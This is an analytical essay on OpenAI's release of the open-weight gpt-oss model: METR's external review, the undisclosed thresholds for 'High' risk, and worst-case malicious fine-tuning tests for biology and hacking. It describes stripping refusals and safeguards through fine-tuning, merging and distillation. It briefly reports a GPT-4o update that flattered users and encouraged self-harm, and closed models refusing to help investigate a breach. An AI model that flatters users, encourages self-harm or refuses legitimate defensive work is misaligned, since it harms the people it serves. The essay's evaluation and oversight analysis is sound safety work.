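METR seems generous in counting the fourth item as implemented. METR had asked about attackers with few resources, but the attacker in the paper has strong infrastructure and perhaps millions of dollars. Wallace and colleagues discuss attackers with fewer resources mainly in a footnote about novices. OpenAI says in the card's appendix that it flagged cost estimates for follow-up. These would help show how many people could afford such an attack.

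OpenAI met the request about refusals more fully. Its results for the anti-refusal version show how much of each gain came from removing refusals and how much from further training.

### Urgent advice that OpenAI declined

OpenAI lists three high-urgency recommendations that it turned down. One was to have the model produce several answers or actions in every test and keep the best, a method called best-of-N. OpenAI had tried this on the hacking puzzles, where it helped only slightly. It said it had already done some of this work elsewhere and expected little from a full rerun.

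This is the most questionable of the three refusals. The fine-tuned model fell short of the experts on two tests, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, and OpenAI reports no best-of-N results for either. Both tests require written answers, so simple voting wouldn't work, but a second model could pick the most promising answer. Wallace and colleagues list this among the methods that might have raised their scores. OpenAI's versions of the two tests have 160 questions in total, so ten answers to each would mean 1,600 answers, which is little work compared with the training. The result might still have been the same, because the second model would also need to recognise a good answer.

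The second recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test gave a unique safety signal and that removing it would leave a major gap, and it considered wider changes to its criteria out of scope for this release. OpenAI had an interest in keeping the test, since it was the one on which its models did worst compared with experts. But an imperfect test of an important skill is better than none, and OpenAI partly answered the criticism by adding TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished procedures.

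The third concerned people who use open and closed models together. An attacker could put each question to a strong closed model and use gpt-oss only when the closed model refuses. The reviewer apparently wanted OpenAI to calculate this combination's score and compare it with that of a closed model whose refusals count as zero. The difference would show how much an open model adds by answering what closed models won't.

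OpenAI declined because closed models rarely refuse the harmless questions that make up most of its biology tests. It named one exception, the long-form questions written with Gryphon Scientific, which are the only ones openly about weapons. The calculation would therefore have been most useful for those questions. It would probably have shown a large gap for open models to fill, but the Chinese models scored about as well as gpt-oss on them, so the result would have been more informative about open models in general than about this release.

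### Whether the counts agree

The published numbers seem inconsistent at first. OpenAI counts 22 recommendations, 12 of them high-urgency, and says it acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. METR submitted 17, which leaves five for SecureBio and Kang. But METR marked only six of its recommendations as urgent, so the other six urgent ones would have to come from those five. METR also says OpenAI reported adopting nine of its 17, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight.

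The difference between eight and nine probably comes from the criteria for High. METR rated that item as partially addressed and left it out of its total, whereas OpenAI lists it as implemented. The extra urgent recommendation could be one that METR made without marking it urgent. If another reviewer made the same suggestion and marked it urgent, OpenAI may have merged the two and kept the urgent label. With these two assumptions, all the totals agree.

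| | METR | SecureBio and Kang | OpenAI's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| High-urgency | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Acted on | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| High-urgency and acted on | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| High-urgency and declined | 0 | 3 | 3 |

On this reading, the three urgent items that OpenAI declined came from SecureBio or Kang. That fits METR's statement, since none of the three is among METR's six. But this is only a guess that fits the numbers, because OpenAI doesn't say in the card who recommended what.

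METR attributes the figure of nine out of 17 to the model card, but the card doesn't contain it. The card uses the number nine only for urgent recommendations from all the reviewers, so METR may have confused the two figures or used one that OpenAI gave it privately. The card's appendix also lists ten adopted items, not 11. One entry may combine two recommendations, but the appendix doesn't confirm this.

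Much of the advice is still private. OpenAI did not act on 11 recommendations, and the model card describes only the three urgent ones. According to METR's table, OpenAI did not implement four of its six proposals for additional tests. METR says OpenAI gave it reasons for declining recommendations, but it doesn't describe those four proposals, so readers can't judge whether OpenAI was right to turn them down.

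### What counts as High

METR asked OpenAI which expert baselines a model would need to exceed to count as High, and why. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". METR noted that this matches the Preparedness Framework, under which test scores are one input to a broader judgement.

METR raised the question again after reading the published paper. This time OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were, how it had chosen them or how the pre-registration worked.

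Pre-registration means writing down what a result will mean before seeing it, so that nobody can change the threshold afterwards. People inside a company can still hold themselves to a private record, but outsiders have to trust that it exists and that the company followed it. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and not change them with each new model. It recognised this is difficult when a developer adds new tests, as OpenAI did with TroubleshootingBench. As a compromise, it suggested that developers share updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests.

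Whether gpt-oss reached High depends on how the threshold is defined as well as on its scores. The fine-tuned model fell short of the experts on both debugging tests but beat a human baseline on OpenAI's other three biology tests. That puts gpt-oss below High if a model has to beat a strong individual expert on every test, but at High if beating the human baseline on most of the tests is enough.

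ProtocolQA mattered so much to METR because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. It may have been all that kept o3 below High, so a mistake in it could have changed the result. Three of METR's six urgent recommendations concern it at least in part. OpenAI told METR that the test measured the ability to detect errors, which its other tests could not measure. In the card's appendix, OpenAI calls ProtocolQA "a required component of the assessment", which could mean either that OpenAI has to run the test or that a model has to pass it.

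OpenAI did publish one "indicative threshold" in the card, the expert baseline of 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench. It also says gpt-oss did not meet the indicative thresholds on complex debugging, which suggests the debugging tests decided the matter. But it doesn't say how it combines the tests, or what would happen if a model passed one debugging test and failed the other.

There is a reasonable case for using judgement, because no written test measures how much a model would help a real attacker, and a fixed pass mark can mislead when a test leaks into training data. Judgement can also make a company more cautious, as it did when OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High.

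Still, METR has the better argument, because OpenAI could publish the scores it expects to be decisive and then use its judgement, explaining any decision that departs from them. Without published thresholds, part of its case for gpt-oss is hard to check. OpenAI often reassures readers that gpt-oss scored below o3, which it had placed below High, but it has not fully published the criteria it used to judge o3 either.

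### How independent the review was

OpenAI chose the reviewers, limited what they could recommend, and decided which advice to take, though METR's recommendations also reached the Safety Advisory Group. METR's nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its statement to OpenAI for review and approval.

OpenAI required METR to make one material edit. When discussing how OpenAI responded to the request for clear High criteria, METR originally mentioned differences between the paper's early draft and the published version. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because it considers the contents of drafts confidential. METR says the edit did not change its conclusions.

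The edit affected the most contested part of the review. Readers can't tell whether the draft included more about the criteria than the final paper, less, or something different. Companies often keep drafts private, so it would be unfair to assume that OpenAI was hiding a retreat. But changes between drafts help show what a review achieved, and the company under review kept this one from everyone else. OpenAI did let METR disclose that there was an edit and what it concerned, and it approved a statement criticising its secrecy about thresholds.

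About four weeks after METR's statement, OpenAI gave its own account of the review in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, saying that the reviewers had found gaps relevant to the decision, "which were addressed as a part of the recommendation feedback loop". This is too favourable, because OpenAI had declined three urgent recommendations and METR was still waiting for the thresholds. OpenAI also said it had provided reasons for the items it did not adopt, but it has published reasons for only three of them.

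OpenAI did become more open about its contracts in the same post, publishing excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. Under these terms, assessors need written approval before they publish, and their own work counts as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit it to those two grounds. OpenAI describes the excerpts as illustrative, so METR's agreement for gpt-oss may have been different. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

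### What changed by November 2026

Outside assessors gained deeper access over the following year, but developers still controlled much of what the assessors could publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought, then approved which non-public information it could disclose. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. OpenAI had handled the gpt-oss statement in much the same way.

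In September 2026, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, shortly after Anthropic made a similar pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that would work inside the company. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, detailed its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The terms give it considerably more access than the gpt-oss reviewers had.

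| | METR's review of gpt-oss (2025) | Transluce's pilot (from December 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Draft paper, data descriptions, o4-mini transcripts | Several models with raw reasoning, selected internal tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
| Contact with OpenAI | Written material and a question session | Six weeks on site |
| Publication | OpenAI approves the whole statement | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions |
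| Explaining restrictions | METR disclosed one edit in a statement that OpenAI approved | Transluce may say whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Who sees the unredacted advice or findings | OpenAI's researchers and Safety Advisory Group | A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Transluce can take disputes to that committee and will report which access requests OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

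Apollo Research negotiated similar rights, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI and may publicly explain the limits of their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another term, which lets OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. The 2025 contract excerpts contain no such protection.

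METR's work at Anthropic shows how much a developer can still withhold under terms like these. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely stated its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe which conclusions they affected, but readers still can't check the redacted evidence.

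Critics of the OpenAI programme have focused on access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. This is a serious limit because staff can point out problems an assessor wouldn't know to look for. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but argued that it falls short of Altman's promise.

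The new assessments also cover different questions from the gpt-oss review. OpenAI says they focus at first on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use. METR, for instance, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. None of the four organisations has announced plans to examine the thresholds for High or how OpenAI would test its next open-weight model.

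## Whether the results justified the release

METR reviewed OpenAI's method but not the decision to release the weights. OpenAI made its case for that decision partly in the model card and partly in the paper by Wallace and colleagues. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. The maliciously fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-120b are close to the most dangerous versions an attacker could make.
2. These versions are below the High threshold in biology and cybersecurity.
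3. In biology, other open-weight models were already about as capable.
4. Releasing gpt-oss therefore added little risk of severe harm.

Two separate arguments could justify the release. If gpt-oss stays below the High capability threshold even in the worst case, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the release no matter what other models exist. The second argument is that gpt-oss, however dangerous it is, adds little to what attackers can do if they could already download an equally capable model. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison with existing models more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could do so little after releasing the weights.

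Either argument can fail while the other holds. If OpenAI underestimated what an attacker could get out of gpt-oss, the model might reach High, but the same attack would probably improve rival models too, so gpt-oss might still add little. If each new open model is only slightly better than the last, comparing it with existing models would justify every release, and only the High threshold would eventually prevent one.

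### How close OpenAI came to the worst case

Wallace and colleagues give three reasons they may have fallen short of the worst case. Their training sets were small and had gaps, their tools were basic, and they did no further pre-training on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They note that many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. Reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to make better use of what it already knows, so the missing documents are a real concern.

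Halving some of the biology datasets seems to have made little difference to gpt-oss, so an attacker may not gain much by adding biology text back. But that result may be weak evidence about the most dangerous documents, which OpenAI removed altogether. OpenAI was in a better position than any attacker to find out what those documents would add, because its filter had already identified them.

Fine-tuning is also only one way to modify a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists several others, including merging two models, deleting some of the weights, and distillation, in which one model is trained on another's output. Many of these are ways to get past refusals, which OpenAI had already removed, so leaving them out probably made little difference to the results. Distillation matters more because an attacker can use it to give gpt-oss abilities from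 a stronger model, including one released later. Wallace and colleagues tried something similar with successful hacking attempts by a precursor of o3, and it didn't help. But the models an attacker could use for distillation today are much better at hacking.

The strongest evidence that further training can achieve more than OpenAI found comes from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning its earlier model, GLM-5.2. In Z.ai's own tests, the score on ExploitBench, the test of building attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.ai had rewarded the model for finding flaws but had not intended such a large improvement in its attacks.

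By contrast, when OpenAI trained gpt-oss to hack, the gain was smaller than the margin of error. One likely reason is that OpenAI trained on 264 puzzles, while Z.ai used a large and varied set of simulated workspaces and had AI agents build some of them because its developers couldn't make enough by hand. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so in principle another group with enough skill and computing power could have trained it the same way.

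This shows that fine-tuning can improve a model's hacking more than it did in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's small gain may have been due as much to the 264 puzzles as to the model. But gpt-oss would not necessarily have improved as much as GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, more than six times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Z.ai's business is also building leading models, whereas Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who couldn't train even gpt-oss from scratch.

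However, an attacker with those resources would no longer choose gpt-oss. Z.ai has since published the weights of GLM-5.3, and anyone able to repeat that training could start with the newer model. Better methods may therefore show that OpenAI's estimate was too low without making gpt-oss much more harmful. An underestimate would have mattered most in the months after the release, when attackers had fewer good alternatives.

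OpenAI was right to assume that people would remove the refusals. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper, a safeguards researcher at MIT, counts 7,000 open-weight models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed, and warns that current defences fail after a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. When *Open Technical Problems* went to press, gpt-oss-120b was getting more than three million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. These numbers reflect how many people want such models and how easily they can get them, but not how dangerous a modified gpt-oss is. An outside group with strong reinforcement learning skills could test that better by trying to beat the scores of OpenAI's fine-tuned versions.

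*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of Z.ai and the AI safety and governance organisation Concordia AI, recommends tests like OpenAI's and describes them as giving tighter "upper bounds" on what an attacker could do. But a simulated attack shows that an attacker can reach a certain level of capability, and a better attack might go further. OpenAI's tests therefore don't establish an upper bound, though they give a good estimate of what a capable outsider could have done in 2025, and a much better one than refusal rates would have given.

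### What "below High" can support

The finding that gpt-oss is below the High threshold is much less certain in biology than in cybersecurity. OpenAI had described o3 as close to the threshold in biology, so even a small underestimate of gpt-oss's capabilities could matter there, while a fairly large one would not have changed the cybersecurity result.

OpenAI also had a stronger incentive to avoid a High classification for gpt-oss than for ChatGPT agent, even though a mistaken release of open weights would be permanent. It treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, and could still launch the product with added safeguards. The same precaution would probably have stopped the gpt-oss release, because OpenAI had no comparable safeguards to add.

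*Open Technical Problems* gives an example of how much that permanence matters. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluation then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, but it could not have done the same for copies of gpt-oss that people had already downloaded.

None of this shows that OpenAI relaxed its standard for gpt-oss. It had placed o3 below High in April, months before it decided on gpt-oss, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was weaker than o3 on average. It is harder to say whether the same threshold should apply to open-weight and hosted models. OpenAI monitored the use of o3 and could ban people who abused it, but it has no such control over someone running a fine-tuned gpt-oss of roughly equal ability.

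Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set lower capability thresholds for open-weight models. A capability that is acceptable in a hosted model can be too dangerous in an open one because more people can modify it and nobody can monitor what they do. One reason for a lower threshold is that attackers can extract more capability than the released model shows. OpenAI had already tried to measure that difference with fine-tuning tests, so adding the full safety margin would count it twice. But those tests don't account for the lack of monitoring or the larger number of possible attackers, so some extra margin still seems right. OpenAI doesn't mention one in the model card.

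Tse and colleagues don't say how large the margin should be. They recommend an overall judgement based on the model's capability, where people will use it, who might misuse it and how well society could absorb the harm. This is sensible, but outsiders would find such a judgement about as hard to check as the "holistic process" OpenAI described to METR.

They also point out that a developer can choose an option between full release and no release. For models in the middle of their three risk zones, they suggest giving vetted researchers access first, or hosting the model while the developer decides whether to release the weights. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, but its documents describe no such stages for gpt-oss.

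A few weeks of hosted access would probably not have caught anyone planning a biological attack, since OpenAI thought such a person would need weeks or months of persistent questioning. But it could have produced better evidence, because more outsiders could have examined the fine-tuned versions while OpenAI could still change its mind. That seems worth a short delay, since OpenAI couldn't reverse the decision.

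### The comparison with other open models

In the model card's introduction, OpenAI says that on most biology tests, at least one existing open model, as released, came close to matching the *fine-tuned* gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI repeats the comparison in the section on its safety approach, but says only that another open model already scored "at or near gpt-oss-120b", without specifying which version of gpt-oss-120b it means.

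In the paper, Wallace and colleagues use nearly the same words as the card's introduction, but to compare other open models with the *released* gpt-oss without a browser, which they consider the fairest match for how they ran the rivals. Their claim is that ordinary open models were about as good as ordinary gpt-oss. This is weaker than the claim in the introduction, that ordinary open models nearly equalled a gpt-oss that OpenAI had specially trained in biology.

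Three of the paper's four tests support the stronger claim reasonably well, since the fine-tuned model had at most a slight lead on them. The claim fails on the fourth, TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss was clearly ahead even without malicious fine-tuning.

OpenAI did not fine-tune the rivals or give them the same browsing tools. Wallace and colleagues say they are therefore "underestimating their true worst-case capabilities", but that they couldn't afford to repeat the training on every model. The omission mostly works against OpenAI's case for release, because it makes gpt-oss look further ahead of its rivals than it really is. If a rival ties with the fine-tuned gpt-oss without that training, it is probably at least as capable, so an attacker who wanted such a model already had one.

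The comparison is less informative about how dangerous the rival models are at their worst. If someone fine-tuned Kimi K2 as hard as OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, it might or might not stay below the High threshold. If it reached High, gpt-oss would add little risk, but only because a dangerous model was already available to everyone. That would matter far more to a government than the ranking of gpt-oss, and OpenAI's tests can't rule it out.

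It is also unclear how much of the lead on TroubleshootingBench comes from skill, since the browser may account for part of it. With little work, OpenAI could have given the three rivals the same browser and rerun the 52 questions, which would have tested the one result that goes against its conclusion.

The last gap is what test scores leave out. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated scores as the only thing that affects marginal risk, and that models may also differ in how easy they are to fine-tune and run, or in how often they make things up. Ease of fine-tuning and running probably counts against gpt-oss, because gpt-oss-120b fits on a single graphics processor, while DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger. Tse and colleagues argue that the cost of running and training the largest open models limits their misuse mainly to people with plenty of resources. If so,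 a smaller model with the same scores makes the same ability available to more people.

The false answers gpt-oss gives may count in favour of its release. It got most SimpleQA questions wrong without a browser, and a novice would struggle to notice a false statement about a pathogen. But OpenAI gives no SimpleQA figures for the Chinese models, so it is unclear whether they are any more reliable.

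The result also depended on timing. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the assessment, and OpenAI relies on them in the card to conclude that gpt-oss "does not significantly advance the state of the art". The fine-tuned gpt-oss had held a small lead on SecureBio's tests when compared with DeepSeek's model alone.

The marginal risk of gpt-oss fell when the new models appeared, even though gpt-oss itself had not changed, because attackers had better alternatives. A developer whose model fails this comparison can therefore wait for a competitor to release something similar. There is no sign that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for this reason, but any company that used the same test would have an incentive to wait.

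### How small steps add up

Wallace and colleagues accept that their approach has a problem, because every open model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. They warn that a series of releases could "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" even if no single release makes a clear jump.

To see how quickly this can happen, suppose a test of dangerous ability has a danger line at 60 points, and the best open model scores 40. Developers agree to release a model only if it scores at most 3 points above the best existing open model.

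| Release | Score | Gain over previous best | Gain over starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 46 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 49 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 52 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 55 | 3 | 15 |
| 6 | 58 | 3 | 18 |
| 7 | 61 | 3 | 21 |

The seventh release crosses the line even though every developer follows the rule. If seven companies each release one model a year, they reach that point within a year.

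Measurement error makes this worse. Wallace and colleagues report margins of error of several points on some of their tests. If the margin in the example were 5 points, none of the seven developers could detect a difference between its model and the previous best, and each could honestly report that it had not significantly advanced the state of the art. But someone who compared each model with the starting point would see a clear gain by the second release.

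A fixed danger line solves most of the problem, because it would block the seventh release however small the step. OpenAI's definition of High for biology works this way because its baseline is fixed at 2021. But the line works only if developers measure their models accurately. If OpenAI-style tests understated ability by 4 points, the sixth model would be released with a score of 58 when its true level was 62.

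Comparing gpt-oss with other models can show that one release changes little, but not that the capability level they have all reached is safe. Because of this cumulative problem, more depends on the finding that gpt-oss was below High and on the biology thresholds behind it, which OpenAI has not fully published.

Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases compound, and they ask developers to review periodically whether the trend calls for a different threshold. But their framework makes this compounding harder to avoid, because they recommend the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones and lighter checks for models well below them. As closed models improve, a given level of ability moves from the first group to the second and gets less scrutiny, though it is no less dangerous. This is acceptable only if defences improve as fast as closed models do.

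### How much risk the release added

The wording of OpenAI's conclusion varies. In the 2025 paper, Wallace and colleagues describe the marginal risk as "minimal" in one place and "small" in another, and say in the abstract that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, they replaced that statement with one saying the results led them to believe that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited".

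The earlier sentence describes what OpenAI did with the results, and the later one is a judgement about harm. That judgement may well be right, but it goes further than the tests, which measured ability. Harm also depends on how many people want to cause it, what else they have access to and whether anyone stops them. The 2025 paper was more careful on this point, since it left the final decision about risk to OpenAI's wider process.

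The case also covers only severe harm in a few areas. Wallace and colleagues say that gpt-oss may have unintended effects in areas they didn't measure. Open models have already caused serious harm that OpenAI's framework would not count. *Open Technical Problems* reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. gpt-oss handles only text and could not be used that way, but the example shows that the worst use of an open model in practice may be one its developer didn't test for.

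A full justification would also weigh the benefits, which OpenAI mostly asserts. It says in the card that open models could be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost matter, and shows that gpt-oss-120b nearly matches o3 on health conversations. It doesn't estimate how many people that would help. Another open model, GLM-5.2, provides one clear example of a benefit. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used it to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models, after the leading American models had refused to help. Defenders, like attackers, sometimes need a model that no company can restrict.

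On the evidence OpenAI had in August 2025, the release looks defensible. The cybersecurity case was strong because gpt-oss was far from the threshold and weak at the tasks that mattered most. The biology case was weaker. It relied on two debugging tests with few questions, a ruling about o3 that outsiders couldn't check, and the fact that rival models would have been available anyway. The availability of those models was probably the main reason the decision was safe. If gpt-oss had been the first open model at its level, the same scores would have been a much weaker reason to release it.

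### Who else has used the method

OpenAI hoped other developers would adopt its approach, but few had by late 2025. *Open Technical Problems*, published in March 2026, examined the documents for ten widely downloaded families of open language models, each from a different organisation and released between January and October 2025. They included Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5. Only OpenAI reported testing what happens when someone tampers with the model. To the researchers' knowledge, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model for which a developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

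The researchers caution that a developer may have done work it didn't report, and that their table isn't meant as a scorecard. OpenAI had measured the danger of fine-tuning more carefully than anyone else but had done no more than the others to prevent it. None of the ten organisations reported training its model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages or adding ways to trace modified copies.

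The researchers think companies have little incentive to do this work, because a developer that runs the test may find a reason not to release its model, while a competitor can avoid that risk by skipping the test. They also worry that, without common tests, developers could pass weak ones by adding superficial safeguards.

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 is the clearest sign that the idea has spread. Tse and colleagues write that developers should treat worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning as "a necessary step for open-weight release". Their example is research with the same design as OpenAI's study, in which testers trained an open model for biological and cyber misuse and compared it with other open and closed models. They go further than OpenAI did by asking for audits with full access to the weights, tests of other kinds of tampering, and new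 tests whenever training methods, tools or the form of release change materially.

Z.ai had taken a different approach three months earlier. On 14 August 2026, it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, selected security partners could use it under controlled conditions. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

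The delay had some value because software maintainers can fix a flaw before attackers get the tool that found it, and Z.ai published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. A two-week head start would do much less against a biological threat. But Z.ai acknowledged, Axios reports, that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. Tse and colleagues' account of the release describes testing by vetted partners but mentions no maliciously fine-tuned version.

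GLM-5.3 would also have been hard to justify under OpenAI's comparison. In Z.ai's tests, it scored 22 points higher on ExploitBench than Kimi K3, another leading open model, but well below the best closed models. Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws and then released it, whereas OpenAI kept private the version of gpt-oss it had trained for hacking. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to GLM-5.3's launch page and warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

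Worst-case testing can show that a model is too dangerous to release, but it can't make the model safer. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They wrote that safe releases would then probably need new methods, such as ways to stop people from training a model for certain tasks. According to *Open Technical Problems*, those methods are not ready, because enough fine-tuning can still undo any model's safeguards. Wallace and colleagues also called for investment in society's defences against biological and cyber attacks, which would help whichever developer released the model.
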